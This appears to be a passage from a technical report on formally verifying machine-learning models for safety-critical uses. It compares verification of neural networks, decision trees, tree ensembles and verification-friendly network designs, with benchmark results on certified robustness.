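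One solution is to verify the program itself, as engineers do for conventional avionics software. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on this task. They wrote 912 problems in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answers in advance, and about half of the properties were true. On average, the verifiers gave correct results on 11% of the problems, incorrect results on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

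More than a fifth of the answers the software verifiers did give were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. Manino and colleagues conclude that software verifiers are not ready for neural networks, although the tools have improved since 2023, when an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. This gap widens as networks grow, even at sizes that ordinary neural-network verifiers can often handle.

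A neural-network verifier can widen its bounds to allow for rounding. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers say it stays sound under floating-point arithmetic. Widening the bounds protects the proof from the verifier's own rounding errors, but the program on the aircraft may still add numbers in a different order or use a different version of a function. Engineers would also have to bound the resulting difference in output.

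Rounding also causes trouble for counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits within a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the input set. If a property held for every x up to 1 but failed at 1.00001, one tool could correctly prove it while another submitted a counterexample that was accepted.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample's input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. They then ran the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. If the output clearly broke the property, the counterexample counted against any tool that had claimed a proof. If the output broke it only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the result did not count against other tools.

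The organisers admit that this does not settle the borderline cases, because their reference software also rounds. Near the boundary of a property, whether a counterexample is valid can depend on the program and processor that run the network. Organisers can choose any reference for a competition, but the reference for a certified system has to be the code and hardware that will be in service. Changing either means checking the margin again.

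## Are decision trees and other simple models easier to verify?

Some kinds of model can be completely verified with one formula or one pass through a list. These models suit DEEL's backward analysis, which starts with provable models and then looks for problems they can solve. But developers often combine many simple models to gain accuracy, or use one to control a machine over time, and either can make verification hard again.

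### Linear and additive models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, giving w·x + b. Over a box with centre c and half-widths rᵢ, its maximum is given by the formula that CROWN uses in its last step:

w·c + b + Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ.

A linear model's maximum over a range of inputs can be calculated exactly. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1, the maximum of 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, at (1, −1). If the maximum violates the safety requirement, the input that reaches it is a counterexample. Even a model with a million inputs needs only about a million multiplications. CROWN uses the same calculation for neural networks, but there it only bounds a relaxation of the network.

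Linear classifiers are almost as easy to verify. The difference between two linear scores is also linear, so local robustness can be checked with one formula for each rival class.

An additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

The curves can have any shape, but each depends on only one input. The model's maximum output over a box is therefore b plus the sum of the curves' maximums, each taken over its own input's range. If a model has 20 curves, each stored as 100 steps, a verifier needs to check at most 2,000 numbers.

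Adding the terms' separate maxima is no longer exact when the terms share inputs. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 1, then |x₁ − x₂|, |x₂ − x₃| and |x₁ − x₃| can each reach 1, so their separate maxima add up to 3, but the sum of the three terms never exceeds 2. Interval bounds on neural networks are loose for the same reason.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree compares one input variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf that stores an output. The comparisons on the way to a leaf limit each variable to a range, so each leaf covers a box, and every input falls in exactly one box. To verify a property, a program visits every leaf whose box overlaps the permitted inputs and checks the stored output. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of leaves. Urban and Miné describe a similar linear-time method for finding the smallest change to an input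 that alters a tree's classification.

Suppose a decision tree estimates how much runway a landing aircraft needs. The aircraft lands at a speed v between 50 and 80 metres per second, and v²/6 metres safely overstates its stopping distance on a dry runway, as v²/4 metres does on a wet one. The safety rule is that the tree's estimate must never be below the formula for the runway's condition. Each leaf gives one estimate, and the required distance rises with speed, so a verifier only has to check the top speed in each leaf.

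| Leaf | Tree's estimate | Longest distance required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 50 to 65 m/s | 750 m | 704 m | proved |
| Dry, 65 to 80 m/s | 1,100 m | 1,067 m | proved |
| Wet, 50 to 70 m/s | 1,250 m | 1,225 m | proved |
| Wet, 70 to 80 m/s | 1,550 m | 1,600 m | fails |

The counterexample is a wet landing at 80 metres per second. Raising the last leaf's estimate to 1,600 metres fixes the fault without affecting the other three leaves, whereas changing one weight in a neural network can change its output for almost every input. A single tree also avoids most rounding problems, because it only compares numbers and returns a stored value.

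However, at 50 metres per second on a wet runway, the tree's estimate is twice the required distance, which would produce many needless warnings. The tree would need 18 leaves for wet runways alone to keep its estimate within 5.6% of the formula, and further inputs such as weight and headwind would multiply that number. The linear model 32.5v − 1,000 is as accurate on a wet runway as the 18-leaf tree, with only two parameters. It is also safe, because it exceeds v²/4 by (v − 50)(80 − v)/4, which is never negative in this range. The best simple model depends on the shape of the function it has to represent.

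### Why ensembles are harder

Single trees tend to fit their training data too closely, so developers usually combine many of them into an ensemble. A random forest averages trees trained on different random parts of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of those before it. In both cases the output depends on one leaf from every tree, so T trees with L leaves each have up to Lᵀ combinations of leaves. Fifty trees of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves each, which gives up to about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations.

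Most of these combinations are impossible. If one leaf requires x ≤ 0 and another requires x > 5, no input can reach both. Such conflicts are most common when there are few inputs. The fifty trees contain at most 51,150 thresholds. With two inputs, these thresholds divide the plane into at most about 650 million cells. All inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so each cell adds at most one combination to check. With the 784 pixels of a small image as inputs, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

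Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured this effect with a tool called VoRF in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*. VoRF could list every non-empty combination for 25 trees of depth 10 that predict vehicle collisions from six inputs. For trees that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, it could list every combination for four trees but had not finished with five after 72 hours.

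No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth on every ensemble. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) cites a 2016 proof by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph that verifying tree ensembles is NP-complete. The 3-SAT formulas used to show that verifying ReLU networks is hard also show why verifying tree ensembles is hard. A clause such as "A or B or C" becomes a tree that tests whether A is at least ½, then B, then C. The tree outputs 1 as soon as a test passes and 0 if none does. With one tree per clause, the sum of the outputs can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. Unlike the ReLU version, this construction needs no extra parts to rule out fractional inputs, because each threshold already converts every number to true or false.

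An ensemble of trees with only one split each stays easy to verify however many trees it has, because their sum is an additive model. Other tree ensembles are harder to verify because individual trees combine several inputs, as well as because there are many trees.

### Tools for verifying ensembles

VoRF works through the trees in order, tracking the box of inputs that reach the leaves chosen so far and dropping a combination of leaves as soon as its box is empty. For some properties it first tries a quicker method, which bounds the output using each tree's highest and lowest leaf values. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves, but the bound is loose because the same input may not be able to reach all of those leaves. The quick method proved within seconds that the forests' predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which is a very weak property because an average of probabilities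 always lies in that range.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) extended the method to boosted trees in a new tool, VoTE. Their later paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, combined the quick and exact methods. The new version uses branch and bound, as neural-network verifiers do. It bounds all the remaining trees at once, and splits the input box along the next tree's leaves only if the bound doesn't settle whether the property holds.

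The table gives some of their results. Each time is the total for a whole test set, either 3,000 collision cases or about 10,500 digit images. The collision inputs, most of which range from 0 to 1, could change by 0.05, and pixels could change by one brightness step out of 255.

| Tool | Task | Ensemble | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoRF | Collisions | Forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 7.5 minutes |
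| VoRF | Collisions | Forest, 25 trees of depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 1.5 hours |
| VoTE, later version | Collisions | Boosted, 25 trees of depth 15 | 96.0% | 34.0% | 5 seconds |
| VoRF | Digits, changes in one 5-by-5 window | Forest, 25 trees of depth 20 | 96.4% | 83.7% | 4.8 hours |
| VoTE, later version | Digits, changes to all pixels | Forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 94.2% | 25.7% | 12 seconds |
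| VoTE, later version | Digits, changes to all pixels | Forest, 50 trees of depth 10 | 94.7% | 31.4% | 2.1 hours |
| VoTE, later version | Digits, changes to all pixels | Forest, 75 trees of depth 10 | 94.6% | No result | Over 7 hours |

Better algorithms cut the time VoTE needed to verify the boosted collision trees from almost ten minutes in the earlier version to five seconds in the later one. Size still mattered, since doubling the digit forest from 25 to 50 trees raised the running time more than 600-fold and accuracy by only half a percentage point. Difficulty also varied greatly between inputs, and in one of the slower experiments a single image took up 34% of the time.

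Fast verification often shows that a tree is not robust. The 50-tree forest classified 94.7% of images correctly, but for most of them, altering pixels by one brightness step, far too little to see, could change the answer. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspect that their models fitted the clean training examples too closely, and suggest adding noisy ones.

Other tools have similar limits. Urban and Miné report that Silva, which is generally faster than the versions of VoTE they reviewed, handled digit-recognition ensembles of up to 150 trees of depth 10. For another tool, each extra level of depth multiplied the running time by 10 to 100. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes exact robustness checks as generally possible for decision trees, though they require a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. That description is fair for single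 trees and moderate ensembles, but the 75-tree forest is an exception.

Devos and colleagues designed Veritas to give useful results even when it runs out of time. It builds combinations one leaf at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the highest value still reachable in every remaining tree. This total is never too low, and Veritas always extends the combination with the highest total, so the first complete combination it reaches gives the true maximum. If it has to stop early, the highest remaining total is still a sound upper bound, which may be enough to prove the property. They found Veritas orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

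### Trees as controllers

A decision tree that controls a machine can be hard to verify even if the tree is small. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) studied whether a system always reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state when a tree picks a new action at regular intervals. This question is undecidable over unlimited time, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. If the number of steps is limited, the question is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

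Both results hold even for the simplest equations of motion, in which the chosen action alone sets how fast each variable changes. Such a system can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the state variables, so predicting whether it will ever become unsafe is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The difficulty comes from the repeated feedback between the tree and the machine, and it remains even though each decision is easy to check.

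Trees also cause a practical problem that smooth networks mostly avoid, because two nearly identical states on opposite sides of a threshold can lead to very different actions. When a set of possible states crosses a threshold, the verifier has to split the set and follow both parts. One of the trees that Schilling and colleagues tested, a quadrotor controller, has 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves. It makes 30 decisions in a row, and each could in principle end at any leaf, so there are about 3 × 10⁵⁸ possible sequences of leaves.

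The quadrotor stayed well below that limit. Schilling and colleagues verified it with the tree as its controller on a laptop, and they report the time as both 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. Other researchers had verified the neural network that the tree imitates, but they had to divide the initial states into 16 parts and spend 10 to 59 minutes on each. The two studies used different software, so the times are only roughly comparable.

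Schilling and colleagues proved that a decision tree with just three leaves keeps a pole balanced on a cart upright forever. The neural controller for a similar task in ARCH-COMP was much harder to verify, though the two set-ups differ. Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are fairly simple, and a first attempt to verify a controller that swings the pole up from a hanging position failed. In their experience, running time depends mainly on how often the set of states crosses a threshold, so the number of leaves doesn't reliably predict how hard a tree is to verify.

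### Turning neural networks into trees

The most direct way to compare a decision tree with a neural network is to convert one into the other. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that converts a ReLU network that chooses between a few actions into a "soft" decision tree, whose questions can involve a weighted sum of several inputs. The algorithm adds a question for each neuron that could still be either on or off, then more questions to find the highest-scoring action, and removes branches that no input can reach. In the paper's smallest example, a network with one hidden neuron becomes the rule "choose action 3 if x₁ is above 0.001, and action 1 otherwise."

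The tree makes exactly the same decisions as the network, so performance does not change. Engineers could keep the network on the machine and use the tree only for the proof. Verification was up to 21 times faster on a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, and up to twice as fast on the pole-balancing task.

These networks were tiny, with two or four inputs and at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The tree is in effect a list of the network's linear pieces, so it can become enormous with more inputs or layers. Chang and colleagues used their own solver and left comparison with the leading verifiers for later, so the 21-fold gain may be smaller against those tools.

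Most other methods train a simpler model to imitate the network, so the two can behave differently. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to imitate networks on tasks that included stacking blocks, delivering packages and steering a small robot. The ensembles nearly always chose the same actions as the networks and reached the goal about as often. The main exception was a simplified version of Airbus's Beluga logistics problem, where some ensembles did worse.

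Using Veritas, Jain and colleagues usually verified the ensembles far faster than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some proofs for ensembles took seconds, while verification of the corresponding network had not finished after 12 hours. A simple structure helps most when the verifier is built to use it. On all but the smallest problems, general-purpose solvers took at least ten times as long as Veritas on the same trees.

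### Networks made of logical formulas

In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a model that lies between a neural network and a set of rules. It turns the state into true-or-false facts, such as "y is at most 5". Each hidden neuron then combines some of these facts with "and" or "or", and each action's score is a weighted sum of the results. The researchers trained these models to imitate neural networks on 26 planning problems and gave the verifier 24 hours for each.

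The table shows the verification results alongside the simulation averages for reaching the goal and for failing. "Copying choices" means the model learned only which action the network picked, and "copying scores" means it learned the network's score for every action.

| Model | Reached the goal | Failed | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
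| Formula network, copying choices | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, copying scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The formula networks were much easier to verify. In the two largest improvements, verification time fell from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds. The verifier proved both of those formula networks safe. It reached an answer for 16 of the models that copied scores, compared with 5 of the neural networks.

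But it did not prove more of them safe. Most of the extra answers were that a model was unsafe. The version with as many safety proofs as the neural networks reached its goal far less often, and the version that performed as well as the networks had only one safety proof. Putrich and colleagues suggest choosing the best version for each problem, since an operator may use the same policy for years. Choosing this way, with safety given priority, produced 4 safety proofs and an average goal rate of 82%.

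Simulation found unsafe behaviour in 18 of the 21 neural networks that timed out, so the neural networks were not necessarily safer. A quick proof that a model is unsafe is also useful, because the developer can then retrain it instead of waiting a day for no answer.

Larger models in this family were also harder to verify. The models in the table used facts taken from the description of the task, such as the conditions for each action. When Putrich and colleagues instead gave the models a separate fact for every possible value of every variable, the average formula grew from 6 terms to 47 and timeouts rose from 14 to 19 for models that copied choices, while the formula grew from 8 terms to 65 and timeouts rose from 10 to 21 for those that copied scores. Good inputs can therefore make a model smaller and easier to verify without making it less accurate.

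### What simple models cost in accuracy

The case for simple models is strongest on structured data, where each input is a named quantity such as speed, temperature or the number of packages waiting. A threshold on such a quantity is often meaningful by itself, so a model with only a few rules can perform well. Jain and colleagues cite Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), who found that tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data. The imitation experiments also support this case, since trees and formulas often matched the networks they copied.

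Chang and colleagues suggest that much of neural networks' success may come from good training methods, not from an ability to represent functions that simpler models cannot. If so, a developer could use a network to find a good policy and then deploy that policy as a decision tree.

This argument is weaker for certification because the tree-based models that do best on tabular data are usually ensembles, which cannot be verified one leaf at a time as a single tree can. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that single trees are good enough for non-trivial problems. Trees can also need more data. For the collision task, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated ten times as many training examples as an earlier study had used for neural networks, so that their forests could grow large enough.

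There is also little evidence from demanding tasks. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani pointed out that no established benchmark compared different types of model on both accuracy and verification. VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP's neural-network category cover only neural networks, so they do not fill this gap. Most of the comparisons above involve problems small enough that researchers could hope for a full proof, and Jain and colleagues limit their claim for tree ensembles to such problems.

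Simple models are less accurate than convolutional networks on images. The best digit forest in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tests was 96.4% accurate, while small convolutional networks routinely exceed 99% on the same images, so the forest makes more than three times as many errors. Handwritten digits are also among the easiest images to classify. A threshold on one pixel gives very little information about what a photograph shows, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears.

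A developer could use a neural network to extract features from an image, such as the position of the runway's edges, and let a tree make the decision. The tree would be easy to verify, but the proof would not cover the feature extraction. If the network misplaced the edge of the runway, the tree could apply its rules correctly and still steer the aircraft off the runway. A proof about the whole system would have to include the network, so for tasks like this it matters whether the network can be made easier to verify.

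## Can a neural network be designed to stay verifiable?

A verifier can prove far more about one network than about another of the same size. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared pairs of image classifiers with the same seven-layer design. One network in each pair was trained only to resist attacks, while the other was also trained to be easy to prove robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, De Palma allowed every pixel value to change by up to 2/255 and ran a verifier on 500 test images. Certified accuracy was 1.2% for the first network and 64.4% for the second. The first network resisted attacks slightly better, so the difference was mostly in what the verifier could prove.

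Designers can aim for verifiability from the start by building the proof into the network's structure, training the network to have tight bounds, making it smaller, or dividing its job among several networks.

### Monotonic networks

A ReLU network with no negative weights is monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Monotonicity can help prove other requirements. Suppose such a network estimates stopping distance on a wet runway from the landing speed v, and its estimate must never fall below v²/4 metres for speeds between 50 and 80 metres per second. An engineer can divide the speeds into 30 bands, each 1 metre per second wide. Within a band, the estimate is lowest at the bottom speed and the required distance is greatest at the top speed. If the estimate at 79 metres per second is at least 1,600 metres, the network meets the requirement at every speed from 79 to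 80.

When one input is divided into 30 bands, 30 runs of the network can prove the whole requirement, whatever the network's size. The proof requires a margin of up to 40 metres, which narrower bands would reduce. The number of runs rises with the number of inputs, reaching 24.3 million for five inputs with 30 bands each.

Some inputs, such as headwind, shorten the stopping distance as they increase, so the designer can feed in their negatives instead. If increasing an input can either lengthen or shorten the stopping distance, its weights in the first layer can take either sign, but all weights in later layers must still be non-negative.

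These constraints limit the shapes the network can learn. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex, so its slope can increase but never decrease as an input rises. It cannot represent a quantity that rises and then levels off, such as min(x, 1). Adding neurons that compute min(0, z) fixes this, since min(x, 1) = 1 + min(0, x − 1), and the network stays monotonic. But no monotonic network can represent a relationship that rises and then falls, so the designer has to know in advance whether the output should rise or fall with the input.

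### Lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those minima. Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces can take this form, though it may need very many linear functions.

A verifier can prove that the output never exceeds a limit c by checking one group at a time. The output exceeds c only if every function in some group exceeds c at the same input. One linear program per group can determine whether such an input exists, so checking a network with 64 groups takes at most 64 linear programs.

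Proving that the output never falls below c is harder. In a counterexample, at least one function in every group is below c, and there can be exponentially many ways to choose one function from each group. If there are only two inputs, however, each function crosses c along a line. Sixty-four lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 regions. The same functions are below c throughout any one region, so the verifier only has to check each region once.

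This explains why a lattice network with two inputs can be easy to verify even with 67 million parameters, the size of the largest one in VNN-COMP. With many inputs, finding the lower limit becomes NP-hard, because a group can represent a 3-SAT clause. If values above ½ count as true, the clause "A or B or not C" can be represented by a group containing 1 − A, 1 − B and C, since at least one of these is below ½ exactly when the clause is true.

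### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. Suppose each score has Lipschitz constant L and the top score leads every other by at least m. If the input changes by a distance r, the top score can fall by at most Lr and any other score can rise by at most Lr. The lead is then at least

m − 2Lr,

which is positive whenever r is less than m/(2L). No smaller change can alter the class. For example, if L is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the network is robust within a distance of 0.3.

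The calculation needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the network, however many parameters it has. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly larger radius, m/(√2 L), for networks where L bounds the change in the whole list of scores, measured by Euclidean distance.

A large gap between a classifier's top two scores guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. In one example, an ordinary classifier's top score on a CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 above the next highest, but its answer changed at a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A Lipschitz-bounded network was guaranteed to keep the same answer within a distance of about 0.24 from that image.

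A good value of L is hard to find. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is the most that it can stretch any vector, and ReLU never increases a distance, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound for the network. In a network trained in the usual way, this bound tends to be far too high, because the vector that one layer stretches most rarely comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. More accurate methods solve one large optimisation problem, called a semidefinite program, for the whole network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) identifies these programs as an obstacle to scaling.

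Most designers instead make every layer's Lipschitz constant 1, so the product is 1 at any depth. Orthogonal matrices do this without losing information, because they rotate or reflect vectors and never change their length. Twenty layers of the reflection (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)/√2 widened interval bounds 1,024-fold, but their Lipschitz bound is exactly 1.

Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal while it changes them. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

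- A penalty can push each matrix towards being orthogonal, but it leaves small errors, so the constant is not strictly guaranteed.
- A formula can turn any table of numbers into an orthogonal matrix, and training then adjusts the numbers. This gives an exact guarantee but adds computation to every training step.
- The training algorithm can move only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Their design replaces convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain, with a shift that moves some features one position across the image. They proved that, when the image's edges wrap around, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts, with or without a change of sign. The network's non-linearity comes from absolute values, which also never increase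 a distance.

A known Lipschitz constant can also prove requirements other than robustness when a network has few inputs. Suppose a network has five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its output has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A grid with 23 cells along each side has about 6.4 million cells, and no input is more than 0.05 from the centre of its cell. If the output at every centre is at least 0.05 below a limit, the output never exceeds that limit. For images, there would be far too many cells to check.

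The approach is hard to apply to transformers. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

The certificates also depend on correct code. A common algorithm for estimating how far a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, it underestimates L and so overestimates the safe radius. Brau and colleagues cite an analysis that found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier rated a digit classifier robust on 98.42% of test images, even though attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe distance.

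### Training neurons to stay on or off

Designers can also keep a network's ordinary structure and train it to have fewer unstable neurons. For each training input, the program computes the lowest and highest values, l and u, that a neuron's input can take when the training input changes within the permitted limits. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the program adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty tends to move the whole range to one side of zero.

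Reducing the unstable neurons from 60 to 20 cuts the number of possible on/off patterns from about 10¹⁸ to about a million. But a network with few unstable neurons is nearly linear around each input, which can make it less accurate. The penalty also applies only around training inputs, so neurons may still be unstable elsewhere.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They first trained networks to have many zero weights, which alone made some previously infeasible proofs feasible. Adding a stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

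A related method, IBP-R, penalises the area of the relaxations. The triangle around an unstable ReLU has area −lu/2, which falls to zero once the neuron is stable. In De Palma's tests on CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, IBP-R reached 79.6% accuracy and 60.8% certified accuracy.

### Training against a worst-case bound

Certified training optimizes directly for provable robustness. Ordinary training lowers a loss that measures how wrong the network's scores are on each image. Certified training computes bounds on the scores for all permitted changes to the image and lowers the loss for the worst scores within those bounds. If the correct class still has the highest score in that worst case, the bounds prove robustness for that image.

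Most methods for training verifiable networks use interval bounds, which are quick to compute. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes them as the core of all recent leading methods. Training on interval bounds alone makes networks easy to verify but reduces their accuracy. Newer methods combine the bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP averages the loss under attack and the loss from the bounds. SABR first finds a damaging change to the input and then computes intervals for a small box around it. That box does not cover every permitted change, so SABR's training bounds are not enough to prove the network robust, and a complete verifier has to check it after training.

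This final check can take a long time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying a selection of MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of training methods under common conditions, found that certified training also produces networks with sparser activations, meaning that more neurons are off for a given input. A neuron that is off across the whole input set adds no cases to a proof.

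Deshmukh and colleagues were much more pessimistic about interval training. They could not verify any CIFAR-10 images on their interval-trained network when each pixel could change by 0.008, and they blamed the large number of inputs. But Kaulen and colleagues verified 55.5% of images with interval training at almost the same limit, 2/255, so the number of inputs cannot fully explain the failure. The network design and training settings are more likely causes.

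### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Interval bounds are among the loosest available, yet they often train better networks than tighter relaxations do. De Palma attributes this to smoothness. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and it works best when each step has a small, predictable effect on the loss.

Bounds tighter than interval bounds can jump during training. CROWN needs a line below each unstable ReLU, and for an input s between l and u, a common rule chooses the line s if u is greater than −l and the line 0 otherwise. If l is −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on the neuron's output drops from 0 to −1, although the neuron has hardly changed. The interval bound stays at 0. Training follows the slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect these jumps.

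Training a network against interval bounds also makes the bounds tighter. They ignore cancellation between positive and negative terms, so the training favours weights that rely less on cancellation. In a network with no negative weights, the bounds are exact.

This is a problem with training, and tighter bounds may still allow better networks. De Palma cites research showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and other work that tries to smooth out the jumps. For now, researchers usually train with loose bounds and verify with tight ones.

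### Pruning and reducing precision

A developer can also shrink a network after training. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that have little effect on the output. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, and binarisation limits them to two values, usually −1 and 1. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, expected all these methods to make verification easier but gave no timings.

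Xiao and colleagues' results support that expectation for pruning. Removing a neuron removes a possible split, while removing a single weight narrows the range of the neuron that used it, which may make that neuron stable. But the amount of pruning does not reliably predict the time saved, because a network can lose 90% of its weights and keep all its unstable neurons.

Using fewer bits does not necessarily make a network easier to verify. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU neuron that is always on is linear, but rounding turns it into a step function. For example, if a neuron multiplies its input by 0.3 and rounds to a whole number, inputs from 0 to 10 produce four different output levels. An exact verifier has to account for every step, which is partly why bit-exact verification can be harder than verification with real numbers. A verifier can instead treat rounding as a small error in each neuron,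 but these errors make its bounds looser.

Binarised neurons cause a different problem because a small range of inputs can produce very different outputs. If the input ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, a binarised neuron can output either −1 or 1, whereas the triangle relaxation of a ReLU neuron is wrong by at most 0.005. This may be one reason that no verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP 2026. Developers can translate binarised networks into pure logic, which suits some solvers, but a solver may still have to consider a huge number of combinations.

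Kuper and colleagues also found that their solver generally handled networks with many narrow layers more easily than networks with a few wide ones. Certified training works better with a few wide layers, so the best arrangement of neurons depends on the proof method.

### Dividing the work among small networks

A network with 300 unstable neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. Ten separate networks, each with 30 unstable neurons, have about 10¹⁰ in total, because the counts for separate networks are added instead of multiplied. Kuper and colleagues note that the developers of ACAS Xu chose a family of small networks because of hardware limits, and that this also made verification easier.

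This works when the requirement can be divided as well. Suppose one network estimates a runway's grip, and a second uses that estimate to compute the stopping distance. Engineers might prove that the first never overestimates grip by more than 5%, then that the second gives a safe distance even when the actual grip is up to 5% lower than the estimate. Together, the two proofs would cover the whole calculation.

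The division can lose information. The first network may make its largest errors only at low speeds, where they matter less, but a single 5% limit doesn't record that. The second proof must then allow for errors of up to 5% at every speed, so it may fail even though the combined system is safe. Engineers can make the limit depend on speed, but this makes both proofs more complicated.

Dividing the inputs instead of the task creates many networks. If a developer divides each of two inputs into ten ranges and trains a network for every combination, there are 100 networks to train and verify. Neighbouring networks may also give different outputs where their ranges meet, which matters if a machine switches between them while it is moving. Dividing the task or the inputs doesn't help verify a part whose requirement nobody can write down, such as one that recognises a runway in a photograph.

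### Accuracy on standard image benchmarks

The table shows recent results for certified training. Each pixel value can change by up to the stated limit. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, with ImageNet's images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. CC-Dist is De Palma's method, in which a network also learns to imitate the internal features of another network trained against attacks.

| Images | Limit | Training method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
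|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Intervals only | 71.4% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Intervals only | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.9% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, reduced | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |

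The CC-Dist results are De Palma's, and the others come from Kaulen and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues' results are probably a little too high because they chose their training settings using the test images, which is common in this field, for comparability. When they used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

Making a network provable greatly reduces its accuracy. De Palma's network trained against attacks classified 88.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 81.6% for its certified counterpart. For changes of 8/255, the figures were 78.2% and 55.1%.

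Work on Lipschitz-bounded networks usually measures a change to an image by its Euclidean distance across all pixel values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a distance of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 brightness steps or all of them by about 0.65 of a step each. Hu and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10. BRONet is an earlier Lipschitz-bounded design, and the extra training images came from an image generator.

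| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
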